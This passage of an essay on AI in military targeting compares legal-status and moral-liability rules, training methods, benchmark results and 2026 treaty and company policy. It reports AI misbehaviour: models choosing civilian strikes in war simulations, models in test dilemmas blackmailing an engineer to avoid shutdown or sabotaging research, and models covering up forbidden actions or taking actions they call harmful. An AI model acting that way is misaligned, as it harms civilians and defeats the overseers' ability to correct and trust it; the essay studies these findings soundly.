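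The handicap would fall mainly on defenders with a just cause, since an aggressor has little reason to install the rule honestly. A treaty could require both sides to use it, but the aggressor could still enter a false probability that its cause is just. The defenders would then spare many of the aggressor's soldiers and get nothing in return.

The machine would also become harder to predict. Infantry who rely on an automatic gun need to know whether it will fire. They can check a target's uniform themselves, but not a probability calculated from intercepted messages and the enemy's conscription laws. Doubt about the cause makes this worse because it affects every target at once. If the threshold is 0.95 and new intelligence lowers the probability that the enemy's cause is unjust from 0.96 to 0.94, every machine in the army stops attacking, perhaps in the middle of a battle. A commander could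 avoid this by fixing the probability before each operation, but the machines would then not respond to new evidence that the war was unjust.

The enemy would try to exploit the rule as well. White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026) consider perfidy between AI systems in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*. Perfidy means abusing an enemy's trust that the law protects someone, for example by pretending to surrender in order to attack. But the law gives no special protection to a soldier fighting under duress, so officers who order their soldiers to send false messages about duress, as the previous section imagined, are probably using a lawful trick. States that adopted the combined rule would need a new ban on faking evidence of innocence, which would be hard to enforce.

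Using liability only to rank targets reduces all these problems. A volunteer who fakes duress moves down the list but stays on it, and a sudden doubt about the cause does not stop the machines. But the invader's machine may still kill the volunteer defender.

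## Can a model be trained to follow either rule?

Developers train a language model on examples and documents until it tends to act as they want, rather than programming it with conditions like those in the previous section. They have plenty of material for the status rule, and the best models in one early-2026 test already followed the law in about nine out of ten simulated decisions. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train or test a model on the liability rule, and anyone who tried would first have to settle what the right answers are.

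### What would a model learn from?

Training material comes in three main forms. Labelled cases pair a situation with the right answer. Written principles explain how the model should behave and why. Human ratings record which of the model's answers people prefer, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those.

| Material | Status rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | Court rulings, the ICRC's worked examples | Thought experiments with disputed answers |
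| Written principles | Treaties, customary rules, military manuals | Books and articles that contradict one another |
| Human ratings | Military lawyers, who share a body of law | Philosophers, soldiers or the public, who share no standard |

The legal material doesn't settle every case. The ICRC's experts disagreed about whether a person assembling a bomb in a workshop is directly participating in hostilities, and nobody has set a numerical threshold for "excessive" civilian harm. A developer could leave such cases out of the training data, or train the model to refer them to a human.

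The gaps are much larger for liability. Suppose a developer asks ten philosophers whether the sleeping conscript is liable, and five say yes because they accept the low bar. A model trained on their answers would learn that he is liable with a probability of 0.5. The philosophers agree on all the facts about him, so better intelligence would not resolve their disagreement, though the model's output would look like ordinary uncertainty about the facts. Whether the machine attacked him would depend on which philosophers the developer had asked.

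A better method would be to ask the labellers only about facts, such as whether a soldier's officers threatened him and whether he could read independent news. The developer would then apply the same standard to everyone. People with different moral theories could agree on many of these labels. But they would still have to label whether the war was just, and Russian and Ukrainian labellers would probably disagree about the war between their countries.

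Hernandez Delgado doubts that it is easier to train a model to follow law than to follow values, even though law is easier to write down. Current methods cannot guarantee that a deployed model will keep to a constraint, whatever its content. The status rule's better source material therefore makes it easier to decide what to teach a model, but does not necessarily make the model more likely to follow the rule.

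### How well do models follow the legal rule?

The easiest test is to ask a model openly for help with a war crime. For *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 such requests based on the ICRC's list of 161 rules of customary humanitarian law. In one, the user asks whether guards can flog prisoners to deter others. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet, and one model each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Mistral Large refused 88.8% of the requests, the lowest share, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all of them.

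The models often refused without giving a reason. OpenAI's o3-mini refused with an explanation in only 8% of cases, compared with 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mavi and colleagues then added a standing instruction that listed acts the law forbids or requires. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explained refusals rose from 25% to 98%, and the share of harmless requests it answered rose from 66% to 94%. Developers can therefore supply part of the status rule as a list when they deploy a model, without retraining it, but there is no such list for the liability rule.

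The requests were mostly blatant, which limits what we can conclude from the high refusal rates. One request was for a drone program that would find hospitals and launch missiles at them, and some models objected but still returned part of the code.

Models do worse when nobody points out that an action is unlawful. Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions, including five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations.

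LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90. LLaMA chose at least one in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. All three chose far more strikes on dual-use sites, between about 15 and 17 per simulation. These strikes can be lawful if the site serves a military purpose and the civilian harm is not excessive.

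GPT-4o had refused almost 99% of the requests from Mavi and colleagues. The two tests used different prompts, but a model's refusals in a chat are evidently a poor predictor of what it will do as a military planner.

The models also became more destructive as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks on similar places. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that would not show up in a test made of separate, unconnected questions.

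Half the actions available to the models were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. But a program choosing actions at random would have ordered about 42 civilian strikes per simulation if every country used all its actions, so the models avoided civilian targets most of the time. Drinkall did not run the same crises with human officers, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

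In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on more realistic material. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked the models to act as the tactical commander and write a plan. Three military law experts turned legal principles into checklists, which three language models used to mark the plans.

| Model | Lawful decisions | Legal constraints mentioned | Scenarios refused |
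|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 89% | 84% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 83% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79% | 75% | 3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 76% | 70% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 39% | 30% | 1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35% | 29% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% | 25% | 2% |

*Results from Li and colleagues, rounded to whole percentages. The last three are small models that can run on a laptop.*

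The models that mentioned the relevant legal constraints most often also complied with the law most often. This suggests that many violations happened because a model failed to identify a legal problem, for example by ordering a strike on a hospital without mentioning its protected status. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate targeting of civilians 19%. When five of the models reasoned at length before answering, their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

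In Li and colleagues' results, models that refuse more military questions also tend to obey the law more often. The correlation across all nine models is about 0.7, partly because the small models rarely do either. The results therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that refusal and compliance are completely unrelated, which it bases on Gemini refusing more scenarios than Claude but complying less often in the rest. But refusals seem to depend more on political sensitivity than on law. The three closed models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar.

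Differences of a few points at the top of the table mean little. The three models that marked the plans were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, so each helped to mark its own work. On a sample of 27 scenarios, their verdicts matched human experts' between 85% and 93% of the time. But the gap between the large and small models is much too wide for marking errors to explain.

Comparable results don't seem to be available for later models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2, which may well score higher.

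All three studies measure compliance with the legal rule. An invader's model could plan an attack on a trench full of volunteer defenders and still score as fully compliant. No published test seems to measure whether models can judge liability. A simple one would describe the same sleeping soldier twice, once as a volunteer who knows his war is unjust and once as a conscript serving under threat. A model following the status rule would treat the two alike, while one following the liability rule would usually show more restraint toward the conscript.

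One WARBENCH result suggests that this would be hard for models with realistic evidence. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the tactical information with conflicting reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score for the military quality of its plans fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction. Evidence about liability will often conflict, for instance when a soldier's messages describe threats to make him enlist but his unit's records list him as a volunteer. A model that relied only on the records would attack him with unjustified confidence.

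### What would human ratings teach?

Developers might try to avoid the philosophers' disputes by asking ordinary people. Surveys suggest that this would teach neither rule.

In a survey experiment reported in *Just War and Unjust Soldiers*, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2019) found that Americans mostly do not accept the moral equality of combatants. Respondents judged soldiers in an unjust war less ethical than soldiers in a just one, even when both behaved identically on the battlefield. Many also supported harsh punishment for soldiers merely for taking part in an unjust war. The psychologists Hanne Watkins and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020) found the same pattern across several experiments in *A Fundamental Asymmetry in Judgments of Soldiers at War*. People thought it more acceptable for soldiers to kill for a just cause than for an unjust one.

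These results seem to support revisionism, but Sagan and Valentino also found that many Americans give soldiers with a just cause more licence than revisionist philosophers would. McMahan argues that a just cause does not remove anyone else's rights. On his view, a child in the aggressor's country is no more liable to attack than a child anywhere else, and soldiers on the just side who shoot her commit murder. A model trained on the public's ratings might learn to excuse those soldiers.

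The questions about punishment also measure what soldiers deserve rather than whether they are liable to attack. If raters mainly judge who is a bad person, the model will learn to target people according to what they deserve, which both theories reject.

Walzer, McMahan and the political scientist Robert Keohane all published replies to Sagan and Valentino's survey. The philosophical dispute does not depend on its results, because a majority can be wrong about what soldiers may do. A traditionalist can add that the respondents knew which side was just, while real soldiers usually do not. Walzer's soldiers in the trenches saw the enemy as men like themselves, and survey respondents at home have less reason to see them that way. A revisionist can use the findings more modestly, to answer the claim that moral equality is common sense.

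The bigger problem for a developer is that the respondents knew which side had the just cause. In a real war, most raters would think their own country was in the right. If they gave the just side extra licence, the model would learn to give it to whichever army employed them. Two enemies could collect ratings in the same way and each end up with a model that was lenient towards its own side's crimes.

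Ratings from military lawyers would avoid much of this under the status rule, because the lawyers would be applying a text under which the cause does not matter. The developer would still need to give them checklists. In the study by Li and colleagues, the language models that marked plans agreed with human experts much less often when the models had to rely on their own legal judgement, and people without a common standard would probably disagree too.

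### Does trained restraint carry over to new situations?

No developer can train a model on every situation a war will produce, so the model has to apply what it learned to cases it has never seen. The most detailed evidence on how models do this comes from Anthropic, and none of it concerns targeting.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that a company is about to shut it down and finds emails it could use to blackmail the engineer responsible. The others tempt it to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers compared several kinds of training for Claude Sonnet 4. Training amounts are in tokens (words or parts of words).

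| Training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

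Training the model on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even when the examples closely resembled the test. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more. Training on advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the material, even though a person had to make the decision in every advice conversation. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader check for misbehaviour.

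The quality of the reasons mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In another experiment, training a model on documents about those principles and stories about AIs that behave admirably reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a further experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

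Kutasov and colleagues also explain that the earlier training failed because nearly all of it consisted of chats, which did not prepare the model to act on its own with software tools. This may also be why GPT-4o refused unlawful requests in conversation but ordered civilian strikes in a simulation, although nobody has tested this. Kutasov and colleagues' model also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Armies would probably give a targeting assistant its own name and role, so they would need to test it under that name.

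More recent evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), who leads work at Anthropic on what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is compatible with the advice experiment, which shows that some training can carry over, but Lindsey describes the usual result, which matters more for a weapon than the best one.

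If the advice method worked for targeting, a developer would start by training the model to advise officers on hard cases, rather than training it on thousands of strike decisions. The model would learn to explain, for example, why a wounded soldier who can no longer fight is protected. The developer would then test it on something quite different, such as a cyberattack on a hospital's power supply. The method suits the status rule well because most of the law's protections have a fairly clear purpose.

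It might suit the liability rule even better in one respect, because philosophers have written very detailed reasons, even though they have not agreed on labels. A developer who had chosen one version of the theory could train a model on those reasons.

The model might extend the reasons too far. Training it to spare conscripts because they are not responsible for the war also teaches it that responsibility makes people targets. The model could apply that lesson to the missile engineer, or to a journalist who supported the invasion. Under the combined rule, the developer could present responsibility only as a reason to hold fire, and separately train the model never to target protected civilians. Nobody has shown that a model would keep the two lessons separate, so ordinary software that checks the legal conditions before every attack would be a useful safeguard.

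Restraint also has to survive changes that others make to the model after its developer has finished it. Drinkall lists Defense LLaMA, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI retrained for military planning. Such retraining could weaken or strengthen restraint that Meta had built in.

Armies that want a model to run on a drone or a laptop may also compress it by storing its internal numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per number to 4, its legal compliance fell by about three-quarters, from 31% to 7.5%, while the military quality of its plans fell by about two-fifths. The other two small models also lost a larger share of their compliance than of their military skill. Compression may do less damage to large models, but an army that tests the full version and deploys the compressed one could have a weapon that still plans attacks but has lost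 much of its restraint.

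## How could compliance be verified?

Before an army relies on a machine's restraint, someone has to check the version that will be deployed. States already have procedures for checking new weapons, which cover much of the status rule but none of the liability rule.

### What weapons reviewers ask

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. The article prescribes no test method, and states need not publish their findings. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) notes that the country has reviewed the legality of new weapons as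 a matter of policy since 1974.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, adds a separate procedure for autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, they must verify, among other things, that:

- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"
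- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves
- someone will watch for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail
- lawyers have completed a legal review

Some weapons don't need this senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships by shooting at objects such as missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Systems that only find or rank targets for an operator to select are exempt too, so a tool like Lavender probably wouldn't need the review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

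The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June, or by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version.

Neither procedure requires anyone to consider whether the people a weapon kills are liable or whether the war is just. Article 36 refers to international law in general, which includes the ban on aggression, but that ban governs the decision to go to war, not the choice of weapons. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. If an invader applied this definition, a drone that killed the volunteer defender on its commander's orders would have worked correctly.

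A state could write a liability test into its rules of engagement, and the American reviewers would have to consider it because they check that operators can use the weapon in line with those rules. They would still have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, and the directive gives no figure. In *LAWS Need Laws*, Hammerton complains that the directive contains no clear framework for judging whether an autonomous weapon is safe or effective. He proposes a risk-benefit analysis comparing test results with data on civilian harm in past conflicts.

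### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a targeting system completes *n* independent trials without a violation. If its true violation rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Testers therefore need about 3,000 correctly labelled trials with no violations to show a violation rate below 1 in 1,000. If the system commits one violation, they need about 4,750 in total. If engineers fix the fault instead, the system is new and, strictly speaking, testers have to start the count again. By this reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's perfect record on 322 unlawful requests, mentioned in the previous section, would show only that its failure rate on similar requests is below about 0.9%.

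Even a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 strikes may be too high, because an army that struck a thousand targets a day would commit about one violation a day.

The bound can also hide a high error rate in one group. If surrendering soldiers appear in 1% of the trials, 3,000 trials contain only 30 surrenders, and a machine that makes no errors in them might still shoot almost one in ten people who surrender. To test surrendering soldiers, wounded soldiers, medics and civilians separately to the same standard, the army would need 12,000 trials. A machine that never fired would pass them all, so testers also have to count how often a machine wrongly spares lawful targets.

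The trials must also be independent. Three thousand images may come from 100 video clips with 30 frames each. If the software tends to treat every frame of a clip the same way, the test provides little more evidence than 100 independent trials would, and the bound is close to 3%.

Repeating all this for every update would be slow. Wood and Hamilton point out that armies have good reason to retrain models on fresh battlefield data, but that small changes in the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. They add that testing one version can take longer than building the next. They suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to review systems during development. This would probably catch design faults earlier, but a retrained model would still need enough trials of its own.

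### Why a battlefield is unlike a test

The 3/*n* rule applies in war only if the test cases resemble the situations the system will face there. Suppose the software wrongly fires on half of all people carrying a certain long farm tool and makes no other mistakes. If one in 5,000 test cases includes the tool, the violation rate is 1 in 10,000, and the system has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a violation. The army then sends it to a farming district at harvest time, where one person in five carries the tool. The same software now wrongly fires on one person in ten.

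An enemy can bring about such a change deliberately. Once it finds a situation that confuses the machine, it can create that situation repeatedly, so an error that was rare in testing may become common in battle. The directive requires tests against enemies who adapt, but testers can include only the tricks they think of.

Several sources of evidence can also be wrong together. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Anyone treating the three reports as independent would have been almost certain that he was right. Ramos concludes that machines should not make lethal decisions in close ground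 combat, though they may work in the open ocean or at high altitude. But the mistake was his own, so his story is better evidence that battlefields are deceptive than that people handle them well.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines an automatic gun that guards a base. Its software targets people who carry weapons, come within a set distance and ignore warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an armed group run towards the base, carrying machetes for protection and ignoring the alarms, so they meet all the programmers' criteria for hostility. In one version, human sentries also judge them hostile. A test that included only attackers and peaceful farmers would not have revealed the fault, nor would having a person confirm the target.

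### What wrong labels do to a test

A trial can verify compliance only if the testers know the right answer. For the status rule, they can often ensure this by staging scenes with actors who wear uniforms, wear civilian clothes or raise their hands. For liability, they would mostly depend on other people's judgements about real soldiers.

Suppose 10% of the liability labels are wrong and each case has only two possible answers. A perfect system would disagree with every wrong label, so its apparent error rate would be 10%. If a system's true error rate is *e* and its errors are independent of the labellers', its apparent error rate is 0.1 + 0.8*e*.

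| True error rate | Real errors expected in 3,000 trials | Apparent errors expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 302 |
| 1% | 30 | 324 |
| 5% | 150 | 420 |

The number of apparent errors would often vary by about 30 in either direction by chance alone. The test would expose a system that is wrong 5% of the time, but it could not reliably distinguish a 1% error rate from zero. Testers would need roughly 870,000 trials to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 0.1% error rate. They would also need to know that exactly 10% of the labels were wrong. If the true figure might be 10.1%, that uncertainty alone would make the system's errors undetectable.

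Wrong labels can also make a bad system look good. If the same people labelled the training data and the test, and wrongly treated every conscript as a willing volunteer, a model that learned their mistake would get a perfect score.

Where the dispute is about facts, testers can re-examine the 300 or so cases in which the system and the labels disagree, and might find a letter or unit record that settles some of them. Re-examining the evidence doesn't settle disputes about how responsible a person must be to count as liable. Dropping every such case would leave only undisputed labels, but if much of the enemy's army consists of deceived conscripts, the test would leave out the people the system will meet most often.

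Testers could instead adopt one version of the theory and label every case by it. A good result would then show that the machine follows that version, for example one with a low bar for liability, but not that the people it kills are in fact liable.

### Seeing, deciding and acting

A machine can break a rule by misjudging the person, by misapplying the rule to a correct judgement, or by doing something other than what it judged permissible, and each fault needs its own test.

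| What to verify | Status rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| It classifies people correctly | Staged scenes with known answers | Real cases with uncertain or disputed answers |
| It applies the rule | Every combination of the legal conditions | The threshold, the alternatives and the limits on harm |
| It acts on its own judgement | Its records compared with its conduct | The same |

Applying the rule is the easiest part to check, at least in ordinary software. The earlier checklist for the status rule has six conditions, each of which can be true, false or unknown. A program can quickly try all 729 combinations and confirm that the software permits an attack only in the one case the rule allows. For the liability rule, testers can confirm that the software never permits an attack below the chosen threshold, and that new evidence of duress never raises the probability of liability. Neither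 test requires knowing whether any real soldier is liable. But a language model applying the rule may respond differently when the same facts are worded differently, and testers can't try every wording.

A model's good answers about the law of war are weak evidence that it will hold fire. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, found that a model could call an action harmful when asked and still take it. Testers therefore have to watch what a model does, preferably in exercises that it cannot tell apart from real operations.

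The separate program suggested earlier, which would check the conditions before every attack, would reduce the danger. But if that program relied on the model's own record of each condition, the model could still record something false. Testers would therefore need to compare the model's records with what its sensors had detected.

People can create the same gap between judgement and action. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. As Hammerton recounts, the ship's targeting system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal. The crew misidentified the signal as military and told the captain that the aircraft was descending to attack. Testing the computer alone would have found no fault, so a military also has to test the software with the people who will use it.

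### What could an outsider check?

The American procedure is mostly closed to outsiders. Only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces can join the working group that supports the senior reviewers, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes how little the Pentagon disclosed about the reviews.

Under the status rule, a neutral inspector could check much of a weapon's compliance without seeing secret intelligence. She could bring her own actors and uniforms, stage surrenders in rain or darkness, and count how often the weapon would have fired. The army would have good reason to keep her results secret, since an enemy could exploit any weakness she found. She would also need to confirm that weapons in the field run the software she tested. The army could give her a digital fingerprint of the approved version,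 which would change if anyone altered the code, and let her compare it with the fingerprints of weapons chosen at random. If the army retrained the software often, her certification would soon be out of date.

An enemy usually sees only the results of an attack. It can record that a drone killed a man whose hands were up, and it can examine wreckage, as Ukrainian investigators did after the strike in Zaporizhzhia. It rarely learns of cases where a drone could have attacked someone and did not.

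Under the liability rule, an inspector would need the intercepted messages and intelligence reports behind each judgement, which no army at war is likely to hand over. She could more easily check the settings, including the threshold and the probability that the army's own cause is just. If an invader had set that probability to 100%, she could report it, but the invader would reply that the setting was correct.

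The enemy would be in a worse position to verify compliance, since it probably regards all its own soldiers as innocent. If the defenders' machine spared a conscript, the invader could not tell whether the machine had classified him as not liable or failed to detect him. If the invader's machine kept killing defenders, the defenders would see an obvious violation, but only because they had already decided which side was in the wrong.

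Under the combined rule, an inspector could verify the legal test in the usual way. She would also need to confirm that the software keeps the two tests separate, so that the test she could not verify can only remove targets.

### Could investigators supply the labels afterwards?

After a strike, investigators have time the machine did not have to visit the site, identify the dead and interview witnesses. This produces useful labels for the status rule, though even here the law is unsettled. According to Pacholska, legal assessments of attacks on civilians usually concentrate on whether the attackers took all feasible precautions, especially whether they verified the target. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the principle of distinction. Some read the principle as objective, so that any attack on civilians violates it. Others think directing an attack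 at civilians implies some intent, and Pacholska finds modest support for this view in court decisions and state practice.

A developer who counted only legal violations could leave out many of the civilians the machine killed by mistake. Counting every mistaken attack as an error would be safer, and lawyers could decide separately whether anyone broke the law.

Investigations are much less likely to supply labels for liability. Armies have little reason to investigate the death of an enemy soldier in a lawful attack, so there would usually be no file on the conscript or the cook. If investigators did open one, they would have to find out what a dead man believed and whether he would have fought without threats. His family would have a strong motive to say he was unwilling, and his officers might say he volunteered. Files on the dead would also leave out liable people whom the machine had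 wrongly spared.

Prisoners could provide some of the missing evidence. An army could have the machine score soldiers before their capture, then compare the scores with what the prisoners say and what their phones and unit records show. But prisoners may lie about duress, they need not answer such questions, and soldiers who surrender are probably less committed to the war than those who fight on. Defectors and captured archives might give better answers years later, in time to test the next system. The work would also be slow, since one investigator spending a week on each soldier would need nearly 58 years to produce 3,000 labels.

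## Who should choose the rule, and what has been chosen so far?

States, armies and AI companies have all set limits on military AI, but none of the main limits is a liability rule. Public debate is mostly about whether the law of armed conflict is enough for machines or they need tighter limits.

### What states agreed in September 2026

States negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the report a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

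The report covers weapons "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without a human operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this wording is very broad and might even include sensors and analysis software that could feed information to such a weapon. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, says the rest of the text affirms that IHL applies, requires human judgement and control, and lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

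On the last day, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained how the definition treats groups of targets. A weapon falls within the definition if officers give it a category, such as enemy infantry, and it selects which members to attack, but apparently not if they pick out a particular enemy formation and it attacks only that formation.

The text does not seem to ban either kind of weapon from targeting people. The ICRC complained in August that the draft lacked such a ban, and in December the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) was still urging states to revisit the idea. A weapon that picks out the sleeping conscript would therefore be acceptable if people exercised enough judgement and control over it and the attack met the other legal conditions.

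Several states stressed how little they had agreed to. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, even where it uses the word "must". The day before adoption, France pointed out that the text was not a treaty (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Russia told the later planning meeting that IHL already applies fully and said it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. Austria wanted more, and complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

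### The ICRC's proposal on human targets

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Earlier drafts had included this restriction.

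The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It worries about wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists. The restriction to military objects addresses the separate risk that a target's use may change. For example, an army might borrow a civilian bus to move troops and return it before the weapon strikes.

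The ban would stop an autonomous weapon from selecting any of the five people in the earlier example, and nobody would have to decide who was liable or which side was just. But a weapon could still destroy a barracks with the conscript asleep inside, because a barracks is probably military by nature. An officer could also approve strikes on named people from a software-generated list.

### How the November conference ended

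The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a new law. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

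Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year. The round of UN talks in Geneva that ended on 21 November instead produced a much weaker mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. States will try "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that talks will continue until 2028.

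The CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a new rule, including a state that already uses such weapons, as Ukraine believes Russia does. This is partly why existing law still governs these weapons even though most of the other states wanted a change. The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would bind only the states that joined.

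### What AI companies allow

The largest AI companies have mostly relaxed their rules on military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its usage policies, though it still barred customers from using its models to develop weapons. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors that November. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons.

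In January 2026 the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic, which already supplied Claude to the department, wanted to keep two exclusions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give them up. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

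Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different statute. As of April 2026, neither court had issued a final decision.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the night of the ban and said its models would not direct autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published allows all lawful purposes, and bars its models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, and the department can rewrite the directive, so on paper this part of OpenAI's limit is only as strict as the government's rules.

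### Is "any lawful use" the status rule?

"Any lawful use" amounts to the status rule for decisions about whom to kill, because the law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack enemy combatants regardless of either side's cause. A model supplied to an invader on these terms could help plan an attack on the volunteer defender.

Aggression is also unlawful, so the phrase could in theory exclude an illegal war. In practice, the customer's own lawyers decide what is lawful, and a government that has just started a war is unlikely to tell its suppliers that the war is illegal. The same lawyers would settle disputed questions about status, such as whether a weapons scientist is directly participating in hostilities.

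Anthropic's limit is stricter, but it doesn't depend on liability either. Amodei justified it by saying that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence and said the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. If reliability is the only concern, the company could lift the limit once its models made few enough mistakes, even if many of the people they correctly identified as soldiers were not liable.

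The table compares these limits, supposing that the invader accepted each of them and wanted to kill the volunteer.

| Limit | May an autonomous weapon select him? | May an officer approve a strike that AI recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law, or "any lawful use" | Yes | Yes |
| September 2026 text | Yes, with human judgement and control | Yes |
| ICRC's proposal | No | Yes |
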